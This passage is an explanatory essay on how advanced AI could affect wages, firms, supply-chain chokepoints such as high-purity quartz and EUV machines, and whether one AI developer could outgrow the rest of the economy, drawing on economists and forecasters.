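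Suppose the production function has exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only about half, and doubling the level of technology would make up for that. Epoch AI thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years after AI can do all human work, but not forever, because physical limits will eventually stop technology from improving while land stays scarce. It guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance that they will within 100 years.

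Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his model, AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes the bottleneck work that growth requires, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because wages for it are too low to make automation worthwhile.

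A worker's wage therefore settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If doing an hour of a plumber's work takes 30 units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce $1 of goods, the plumber earns $30 an hour. Further growth comes from adding computing power, which doesn't raise this wage.

That is why the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls towards zero. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of compute. If data centres supply another 100 units, workers get half of all income. If data centres supply 9,900, workers get 1%, although their pay has not fallen. People could still sell their labour, but if everyone stopped working, output would drop by only 1%, so the owners of the computers could manage without them.

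Restrepo also finds that average wages end up higher than before AI. He reasons that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market, their combined pay can't stay below what they could earn there.

This argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need fields, buildings and energy, and its residents would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but says that the total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. Even so, a worker who rents a home and owns no land could be worse off. Restrepo also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage.

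The model also assumes competition. If one developer had the only capable system and priced its goods just below what human producers charge, prices would barely fall and most of the gain would go to the developer. Some workers can also suffer large losses that don't show up in an average. If an algorithm suddenly learns the last task in someone's trade, that person's wage drops at once when compute is plentiful, but gradually when compute is the bottleneck.

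### How firms organise work

The other condition is that working with people takes less of the AI system's time than it saves. In the cooking example, an hour of human work saved the system half an hour. If the system needed more than half an hour to give instructions and check the food, the developer would do better without the cook.

In today's jobs, working with AI often makes people more valuable. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains this with a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours a worker spends on it. With 20 hours on each, output is 20 × 20 = 400. If AI does one task at a quality of only 15, the worker can spend all 40 hours on the other, and output rises to 15 × 40 = 600.

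But the same multiplication can also mean that using a person lowers output. If AI later reaches a quality of 100 at both tasks, it produces 10,000 alone, and having a person do one of the tasks would cut that to 4,000. Trammell made this point in the interview with Patel. Patel expects companies to design entire production processes around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people.

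Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* gives a different reason to expect human work to last. In early industrial England, merchants gave weavers wool to work on at home and paid them by the piece. A contract could set a price per yard but couldn't specify how to judge the fibre or train an assistant, so factories gradually brought the work under one roof. Employment solves this kind of problem because the employer pays a fixed wage and in return can direct work that nobody could fully describe in advance. Even a brilliant AI couldn't write a complete contract, because it wouldn't know how hard a worker intends to try, and the worker wouldn't know whether the firm will keep its promises.

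This explains why firms employ people instead of buying each piece of work separately, but not why they would need people at all. A company staffed by AI wouldn't need to guess how hard its employees were trying, though it would need to trust its AI.

Serôdio's point that economic change takes time is stronger. Factories took half a century to displace cottage production, and the productivity gains from electrification took forty years to appear. Existing companies may be just as slow to reorganise around AI, but start-ups need not be.

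The change could also be sudden within a single job. A firm has little reason to spend $10 million to automate one of a job's 20 tasks if it still needs the worker for the other 19. Once only one task is left to automate, the same investment saves the worker's whole wage. A job can therefore seem safe, and even pay more, until shortly before it disappears.

### Goods that people value because people make them

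If customers want a person to do the work, the cost of replacing that person doesn't cap wages. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to spend more on goods and services of this kind as AI makes everything else cheap. He reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. He also notes that Starbucks has rolled back some of its automation and is hiring more baristas per café. He counts teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as this kind of work, and says these fields employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

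Trammell is less hopeful, although he agrees that the usual argument for a collapsing labour share is too quick. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls these goods "human-intrinsic". In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost none of their income on human performers, because inventors keep creating other things to buy. AI would speed up that process. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because performers are a much narrower group than nurses and teachers. The art experiment can't show what share of their income people would spend on human work after decades of new products.

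Even strong demand for human work wouldn't necessarily protect the companies that sell it now. If customers want a human barista, baristas can still sell their labor, but an AI developer that opened its own cafés could hire the same baristas as Starbucks.

### Firms and the owners of scarce inputs

This difference between the barista and the café company applies much more widely. A person's time and a hectare of land exist whether or not anyone uses them. Even if AI is better at everything, each usually has some use that its owner can charge for. A firm combines such inputs. If another firm can make the same good from them more cheaply, the workers and buildings can move to that firm, and the first firm has nothing left to trade.

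In Ricardo's example, Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, yet both countries gained if England made cloth and imported wine from Portugal. An English winemaker would still have gone out of business, while the workers moved into cloth. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) notes that within a market, businesses with lower costs can charge less and win the customers.

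Suppose a law firm charges $10,000 for a contract that takes a lawyer 25 hours. If AI can draft the contract for $20 and a licensed lawyer needs one hour to check it and accept responsibility for it, competition brings the price down to about $420. The lawyer still earns $400 for that hour, but the firm can no longer bill for the other 24. Unless clients order far more contracts, there will also be too many lawyers, and their fees will fall.

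A law licence belongs to the lawyer, who can take it to another firm. The firm itself may still have a trusted name and enough money to pay if something goes wrong. Imas told Patel that licensing and the need for someone to take responsibility for the work would help keep humans involved in law. Trammell thinks such barriers are temporary.

A mine is much safer because its ore can't move. The owner of the copper mine described earlier could sell or lease it to whoever ran it best. A contractor that supplied only diggers and crews would have no such protection if an AI-run contractor did the job for less. Many companies both own assets and operate them, so AI could destroy the operating business while making the assets more valuable. The mine would still lose value if AI led to a cheap substitute for copper.

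A brand is scarce because the law stops others from using it. It can outlive the firm that created it, since another company can buy the name and have someone else make the product. Imas gives the example of an Armani suit, whose buyers pay for the name and its reputation as well as the cloth. If AI cut sewing costs for every suit maker, the owner of the name might keep most of the extra amount buyers pay for it.

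The danger for brands is competition from new products. In an example from Trammell, reported in Economic Forces, original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market fell from half to less than a fifth over decades as new drinks appeared. Its sales could still have risen if the market grew to more than two and a half times its earlier size. But AI might invent new products much faster than soft-drink companies did.

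A software company is probably the most exposed. Its main product is code, which AI can increasingly write, and others can hire its programmers and rent the servers it uses. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay it $20,000 a year, and AI cuts the cost of building an equivalent program to $50,000. A competitor could recover that cost from three customers in a year. The original company could then charge more than its competitors only to the extent that customers find it expensive or risky to move their data and retrain their staff.

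Some software companies have valuable assets besides their code, such as years of medical records that nobody else may use, or a marketplace where buyers come because the sellers are already there. A developer with far better programmers would still have to pay for access to these assets or spend time building its own. A company has much less bargaining power if its customers own the data and can export it in an afternoon.

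## How far AI depends on human labour, materials and suppliers

A leading developer may need very little from a software company, but it needs a lot from the companies that build and supply its data centres. A system that outperformed everyone at intellectual work still could not provide for itself:

- chips and the machines that make them
- electricity and a connection to the grid
- refined minerals such as copper and gallium
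- construction crews for new data centres and power plants
- repairs when a cooling pump or a power supply fails
- legal permission to build, import and operate

More money only slightly speeds up the supply of some things AI needs. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts the typical wait to connect a new American power plant to the grid at about five years, up from less than two in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years, and a new mine can take more than ten from discovering the ore to first production. A developer can avoid the grid queue by putting gas turbines next to its data centre, but then it has to wait for a manufacturer to supply them.

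### From quartz to a working chip

Chipmakers need quartz both as a source of silicon and for crucibles, the pots that hold the molten silicon. Smelters turn common quartz into silicon metal, which other plants refine until it is extremely pure. A wafer maker then melts the silicon at more than 1,400°C and slowly pulls a cylindrical ingot out of it. The American Ceramic Society explains that each crucible works only once and must be very pure, because impurities would leak into the silicon. A single mine, at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, supplies roughly 70% to 90% of the high-purity quartz for crucibles.

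In 2024 Hurricane Helene cut off access to the quartz deposits at Spruce Pine. TechInsights' *Hurricane Helene Disrupts Access to the World's most Critical Quartz Mine* mentions other deposits in Africa, Brazil and Russia, but none that match Spruce Pine's. Producers are expanding, but according to CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, much more top-grade quartz is unlikely to arrive soon because few comparable deposits exist.

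The wafer maker slices the ingot into thin discs. A chip factory, or fab, coats each disc with light-sensitive chemicals and prints the circuit on it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Another plant then joins the finished processor to fast memory, a step called packaging. The market shares below come mostly from the chokepoints study, and the names of the wafer makers come from *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

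| Step | Who supplies it | Where people are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Spruce Pine, 70–90% | Mining, haulage and road repair |
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | Running and repairing furnaces |
| Wafers | Five firms, 90%, with Shin-Etsu and SUMCO among the largest | Growing, slicing and inspecting ingots |
| EUV printing machines | ASML, 100% | Assembling and servicing each machine |
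| The most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | Adjusting and repairing the fab's machines |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% | Much the same work in memory plants |
| Packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Setting up and testing production lines |

The Dutch company ASML is the hardest of these to replace. To copy its EUV machines, China would also have to copy a supply chain of more than 5,000 specialised firms, according to an analyst quoted in The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*. Even ASML and its largest customers change their equipment slowly. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, began an industry-wide effort to introduce larger photomasks, the plates that carry a circuit's pattern. They aim to have a pilot line by 2031 and use the masks in production by 2033. Better AI could shorten the design work, but somebody still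 has to build and test the machines.

### Self-sufficient AI and the stages before it

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a strict test of whether AI is independent of people. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power plants, mine the quartz, make the chips and construct the buildings. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, those robots would already have to be in place, so it would not be enough for AI to be capable of the work.

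In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra describes three stages on the way to full automation, defined by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped work. In every major sector today, output would fall to zero.

- At adequacy, machines can produce something without people, however badly.
- At parity, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would.
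- At supremacy, output would rise if the people left.

Suppose a fab makes 100 wafers a day with both people and AI. If it could make 5 without people, it has reached adequacy. If it could make 40 without people but only 30 without AI, it has passed parity. If it could make 110 without people, it has reached supremacy. Farming is heavily mechanised but far from adequacy. Cotra thinks removing all the machines would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but removing all the people would cut them to nothing.

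Cotra expects AI to pass through the stages in AI research first. She thinks it is already close to adequacy in research, and that parity might follow about two years later and supremacy within another year. Production, the whole chain of mines, fabs and power plants behind AI, would come later because it requires robots in a great many places.

A developer would therefore want to keep human workers long after it could survive without them. In the fab that has passed parity, losing the human workers would still cut output by 60%. AI that could do without human labour would not make any one developer independent of its suppliers. For example, if a mining company owned the robots at the quartz mine and TSMC owned those in the fab, the chain would need no human labour, but the developer would still have to buy from both companies.

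### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed, and the two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* in the magazine Asterisk. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

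Lee and Cotra disagree partly about what is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Lee blames the bodies, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks poor control is probably the larger problem, as it was for self-driving cars, and control is improving quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports her view with the example of amputees who farm and weld using a split hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers adapted machines for them, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

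Robots may depend on human labour for repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days. If each robot broke down once a week and took a person four hours to fix, a million robots would need 100,000 full-time repairers. If each broke down once a year, about 2,000 would be enough. Robots could eventually repair one another, but not well if they still broke down every week.

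Lee also argues that much of what chipmakers know exists only in their employees' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge before those workers are gone, because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could also work out a lot by trial and error.

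Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether it is that profitable. Lee doubts that a fab would run much faster without people, and if it didn't, automating it would save only some salaries. Cotra expects the larger gain to come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build fabs in the United States. Lee agrees that new fabs would be very profitable, but he suspects that the bottleneck is the Taiwanese experts' knowledge rather than the physical work.

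For most jobs, Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of the work with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. Those people would have to live near the work, because someone has to be at a mine in Chile or reach a cable in a crawl space. Cotra guesses that AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

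Lee's evidence is better on how long physical businesses take to grow. He once wrote that Starship's delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Chips earn higher margins than lunch delivery, though, so chip production might grow faster. Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent system invents tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. We can't infer much about that route from past robotics.

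On either forecast, a developer that took a six-month lead would still need people and suppliers at that point, unless its system was so far ahead that it could do many years of engineering in a few months.

### What a supplier can demand

How much a supplier can charge depends on how long the AI developer would take to replace it. Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion a month without a supplier's machine and would need 30 months to build its own. It would pay the supplier up to $60 billion, plus the cost of developing the replacement. If AI cut the 30 months to three, the supplier could charge only about a tenth as much.

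The damage from losing an input depends little on its normal price. If a $30,000 chip contains $1 worth of gallium, a tenfold rise in the price of gallium adds 0.03% to the chip's cost, but nobody can make the chip without gallium. The chokepoints study therefore treats loss of supply, rather than a higher price, as the threat. China produces about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

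Even so, China's hold on gallium might not last long if a buyer were determined to end it. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore into alumina. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. Existing refineries could supply about five times what the world now produces if their owners installed equipment to recover it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan used to produce gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. A rich AI developer could pay a refinery to start again and guarantee to buy the output. China's bargaining power would then last only until the equipment was installed.

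To have bargaining power, a supplier also has to be able to refuse an offer. A mining company that is deep in debt may have to take the first good one, and a signed contract may oblige it to deliver. The developer could also try to buy the supplier, hire away its engineers or order parts directly from the supplier's own suppliers. If the developer bought the supplier, the shareholders would get at least the price they were willing to accept, so their business would not have been worthless.

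A supplier can more easily refuse the leading AI developer's terms if another developer will soon have equally good AI. Suppose the leader's system would help a maker of chip machines earn an extra $5 billion a month, and the leader demands 90% of that. If the machine maker accepted, it would gain $12 billion over two years. Suppose instead it waited six months for a rival to catch up, and competition between the two developers then let it keep $4 billion a month. It would gain $72 billion over the same two years. A short lead therefore weakens the developer's position with its suppliers as well as with its customers. The machine maker would have no reason to wait if the leader could stay years ahead.

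ASML could stop the most advanced chip production by itself, but wafer makers would have to act together. If one of five wafer makers refuses to sell, the developer can order from the other four. All five could form a cartel, but that is illegal in most countries, and each member would earn more by breaking the agreement. Governments can force sellers to act together, because an export ban applies to every seller in the country at once.

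Even companies with many competitors can do well for a while when parts are scarce. Chen (2026) reports in *Beyond GPUs* that AI-driven shortages had spread to chip materials and components by June 2026. The power semiconductor makers Infineon, Texas Instruments and Yangjie Technology had raised their prices. Such gains usually shrink once suppliers add capacity.

Several sole suppliers in one chain can also demand more between them than there is to share. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and is worth $40,000 to the developer, leaving $30,000 to share. If four sole suppliers each hold out for a margin of $10,000, they ask for $40,000 in total and nobody gets anything. A developer could avoid this by buying one or two of the suppliers, if competition authorities allowed it.

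### Which firms dependence protects

Very few firms are in ASML's position. Most of the economy consists of companies like restaurants, retailers, law firms and insurers. A developer could get anything they sell elsewhere within days, so they can't threaten to withhold anything it needs.

Many more firms contribute to AI indirectly. ASML has thousands of suppliers, and each of those has its own suppliers. A company that makes ordinary screws may well sell to one of them. But if an AI-run factory made the same screws for less, the customer would switch and ASML's production would continue as before. AI would still depend on someone making screws, but that wouldn't guarantee the original company any business.

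The same is true of the supermarkets and clinics that serve the people who keep AI running, since a developer could open its own.

AI's dependence therefore strongly protects a few owners of things that take years to replace, such as EUV machines, advanced fabs, exceptionally pure quartz and existing grid connections. A government that controls one of these could extend the protection to other firms, for example by letting ASML sell to a developer only if the developer kept selling access to its AI. Other firms can't count on this, because a government might prefer to ask for money or military help.

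### Outgrowing everyone else

The argument's supporters can reply that this dependence is temporary. A developer could sell AI services, use the revenue to buy labour and materials, and build automated factories that produce more robots and more factories. It would need outsiders less and less, and eventually its own industry would be larger than the rest of the world's.

How long this takes depends mainly on the growth rate. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1% of world output, or roughly $120 billion a year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. The rest is then 999 times as large. If the sector doubles every d years, it catches up after:

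t = ln(999) / (ln(2)/d − ln(1.03))

With d = 1, this gives 6.91 / (0.693 − 0.030), or 10.4 years. The table shows other cases:

| Sector doubles every | Starting at 0.01% | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29 years | 22 years | 14 years |
| 1 year | 14 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 3 months | 3.4 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 month | 13 months | 10 months | 7 months |

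Making the first investment ten times larger saves only a little over three doublings, so a developer would gain more from faster robots.

Binder gives the most careful estimate of the doubling time. He uses American data from 2017 on what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that robots and chips replace all the workers. He estimates that the economy could then double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because new factories are of little use without new workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An automated economy could build robots to staff its new factories. A $30,000 robot that replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work.

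The 1% to 5% of work that Lee leaves to people would not prevent most of this growth. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. However, people would keep some bargaining power.

Production would grow more slowly in the early years than the table suggests, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce today. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. Binder acknowledges in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his longer series on the subject, that most economists expect far less, at best a few percentage points of extra growth. His figures show how fast production could expand if AI and robots could do every job, an assumption Lee disputes.

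### Whether a single company could do it

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the same route for countries. It starts from the possibility that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, so a leading country would keep extending its lead. Trade weakens this argument because smaller countries that trade with one another grow like one large economy. A country would therefore need more than half of world output, alone or with its allies, to outgrow everyone else. The United States now has about a quarter. Forethought thinks the US share could reach about 70% if AI raised it as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's.

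In an appendix, Forethought applies the argument to an imagined company that has a monopoly on the best AI and has somehow acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The company has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital. To match that in nine months, the company's capital would have to double 8.6 times, or once every 32 days. If it doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. If it doubled every month and a half, it would reach only $64 trillion, and at Binder's rate of one doubling a year, $1.7 trillion.

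Forethought originally thought capital was unlikely to double every month, because it expected doubling to take about a year once AI matched human workers. A later note calls monthly doubling more plausible, since a company would start building with the much better AI that exists at the end of a software intelligence explosion. That conclusion depends on how far software alone can improve and how quickly it can then design robots that build more robots, both of which are uncertain. The company would also have to fight off antitrust cases and a government worried about its potential military power.

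### Imitation, embargo and raw materials

The growth table assumes that everyone else keeps growing at 3% a year while one company automates. A rival group might instead get equally good AI six months later and invest ten times as much, starting at 1% of world output. By then, the leader will have grown from 0.1% to only 0.14% if automated industry doubles yearly, or to 0.4% if it doubles every three months. In both cases the rivals start ahead and stay ahead. The leader is clearly ahead only if automated industry doubles monthly, which takes it past 6%.

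Binder's series includes a model of what a large investment can do. An automated sector with capital K reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g, while the existing economy, with output Y, adds a fraction s of its output each year:

dK/dt = gK + sY

Suppose it takes $3 of capital to produce $1 of output a year, and the robot sector would double every year by reinvesting its own output. If 0.1% of the existing economy's output is also invested in the sector each year, it matches the existing economy after about 11 years. If 10% is invested, it takes about 4.4 years. A developer that wanted to build alone would compete with all the other investors who want to own robots. Forethought calculates in its earlier paper that even a $100,000 robot might pay for itself in less than six months, and expects such returns to attract a large amount of outside capital.

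Selling AI services also tends to spread the technology. An American developer, for example, would earn the most from its system by having it advise workers in existing German factories, so the first advanced robots might be made in Germany. If several developers competed for the work, the factories could keep most of the gains. Forethought considers this spread the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, because to prevent it the country would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. The spread would be less of a problem for a single company, which can decide what to sell and to whom.

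Copying the leader's robots might also be too slow. If the leader's AI improved them a hundred times as fast as human engineers could, a team that needed six months to copy one would have an obsolete model. Engineers with an AI almost as good as the leader's would be much quicker, and they would have a finished robot to take apart. So whether imitation works, like the supplier's decision to wait, depends on how far behind the second-best AI is.

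An embargo would slow the sector most if it came early. Suppose the sector doubles every year while it can buy parts from outside, but every three years if it has to make everything itself. It would need 10 years to match the rest of the world without an embargo, 34 with an embargo from the first day, and about 23 in total if the embargo began after five years. A country that already had more than half of world output could better withstand the loss of trade. In Forethought's example, everyone's output falls to a third, and the leading country is still ahead.

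It is hard to organise an embargo against an AI company that pays well, because every supplier has a reason to keep selling. After five years of yearly doubling, the AI sector would make up less than 3% of world output, and governments would have about five more years to react before it matched the rest of the economy. If it doubled every three months, they would have about 16 months from the time it reached that size, which is less than many governments take to pass a law.

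Limits on raw materials would matter later. A sector with 3% of world output could get its ore by outbidding other buyers. By the time it matched the rest of the world, total demand for ore would have at least doubled, and every further doubling would add as much as the whole world uses now. Even then, mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's data, so a tenfold rise in its cost would make everything about 9% more expensive. He expects oil to be the only resource that runs short. If the economy stopped burning fossil fuels, its doubling time would be closer to two years, and a sector that started at 0.1% would take 22 years instead of 10. A reader of his series calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. Industry would use less of both, but electronics can't easily do without gold.

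Even if one company outgrew the rest of the world, other businesses would not automatically become worthless. If the sector doubled every year for 21 years, the rest of the world would then produce about 0.1% of total output, but at 3% annual growth it would produce 86% more than at the start. Its firms could keep trading with one another, as in Restrepo's zone without AI, unless the company took their customers or outbid them for the land, energy and minerals they need.

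Suppliers that sold ore and machines to the developer as it grew would face the risk that it later refused to sell its best products for money. They could then spend their earnings only on what the rest of the world made. A supplier that foresaw this could ask to be paid in shares, as long as the developer still needed that supplier enough to agree.

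## Whether the wider economy can absorb the shift

A developer wouldn't have to outgrow the rest of the world to put a great many firms out of business. The argument's fifth premise is that it would do so before rivals or governments respond. How much harm this does depends on whether the wider economy can absorb the loss of the old firms, which means that three things have to hold:

- Output keeps rising.
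- People keep an income.
- Contracts, debts and pensions survive.

An economy could manage some of these and fail at others. Robots could double a country's output while most families lost their wages. A banking crisis could also wipe out people's savings, even if output and wages recovered within five years.

### The American economy in late 2026

AI has had only a small visible effect on American jobs so far. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), but the rate fell that month because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, while prices rose by 3.7%. The economist Carl Weinberg still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job already have one.

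The bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023, or about one American worker in 800, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, gives a figure of only about 1,200 for October and doubts that AI explains all the cuts, since there is little evidence that it has made workplaces more productive. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out people whom companies decided not to hire. The new construction jobs don't cancel out the layoffs, because a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician and the construction work ends when the data centres are finished.

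Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 15 million Americans. It also finds that companies have tended to wait for recessions to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, data from a growing economy are a poor guide to the next downturn.

Workers' share of income was already falling before modern AI could have had much effect. In American private business, it fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023, according to data used in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

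None of these figures covers the extreme case, in which one AI system does almost everything better than people. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, any lasting effect of today's AI is likely to take years to appear in employment data, as the effects of earlier technologies did.

### Weak links and output

A weak link is an essential task that limits output however well the other tasks are done. Even if a hospital's AI diagnoses every patient in a second, the hospital can't treat more patients than its nurses can look after. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

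The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do, with firms choosing whichever is cheaper. To apply the model to American data since 1950, they needed to know when machines took over each task. No official statistics record this, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it, a step they call "heroic". By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

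In the model, a firm switches from a person to a machine as soon as the two cost the same for a task, so it gains almost nothing at first and benefits later as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At that rate, if wages and machine rental costs stay the same, a machine that costs as much as a person for the same work today will cost about half as much as the person in 20 years.

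They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023. Faster machines on the old tasks would have helped little, because the tasks people still did would have limited output. Under a different assumption about how closely tasks depend on one another, the loss is at least 57%. The result depends much more on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks moved to machines. If they moved only half as fast as estimated, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to as little as 0.1.

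The same model gives a formula for the effect of making some tasks free:

new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of all spending that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily production can use more of one task to make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so making some free adds nothing. The formula holds only when σ is below 1. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, because enough of the free tasks can replace all the others. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

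| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 and freed workers and machines move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.02 times | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 27 times |

Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so perfect, free software would raise output by at most about 2% at either value of σ. Even free and unlimited AI for tasks that make up a third of the economy, or roughly half of all paid work, would raise output by less than 20% if σ is 0.3.

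The formula assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks stay idle, so it understates the possible gains. The last column of the table assumes instead that they all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as those already there. The exponent then becomes 1/(1−σ), and making 90% of tasks free raises output 27-fold. A laid-off programmer won't immediately be a good nurse, so the true figure probably lies between the second column and the last. How well people can change jobs therefore affects total output as well as their own incomes.

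Economists also don't know σ very precisely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and mentions estimates both below and above 1. If σ were 0.75, making half of all tasks free would raise output eightfold, even if no workers moved to other tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation helps researchers find new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In an updated version of this fast case, which Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

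In the model in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), the very long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they can, income becomes infinite, before 2060 in the fast case and after about two centuries in the slow one. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at them. In the slow case, the two assumptions give almost the same results for the first 75 years.

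The other businesses in the argument benefit from weak links. Jones notes that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns. As diagnosis gets cheaper, a clinic with good nurses can charge more for their time, though the nurses may get most of the increase by threatening to leave.

### The case that the model automates too slowly

Critics think the simulations that predict slow change leave out what is special about AI. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's building blocks ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, but in practice companies would pay inventors most to remove whichever weak link was holding them back.

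The formula shows how strong this incentive could become. With σ at 0.3, making the first 5% of tasks free raises output by 2%. Once 90% are free, making half of the remaining tasks free raises output by 35%. A robot that could do a nurse's work would then be worth a great deal, so investors would put far more money into building it than they do today.

The essay also objects that the model can't represent self-improving AI, because it treats AI research like any other research. The model leaves out digital workers, which a company could add just by buying chips and which would relieve the model's main constraint, the slow improvement of human labour. Its parameters come from decades of data ending in 2023, before AI agents did much useful work.

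General-purpose robots would depart even further from the pattern in the data. In the past, engineers automated one task at a time, but a robot that could learn any manual job would move many tasks from people to machines within a few years. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. How long people keep the rewiring depends mainly on when capable robots arrive, and so on whether Cotra's estimate of ten years or Lee's of fifty is closer. Patients and parents may want a person for the other two jobs however good the robots get.

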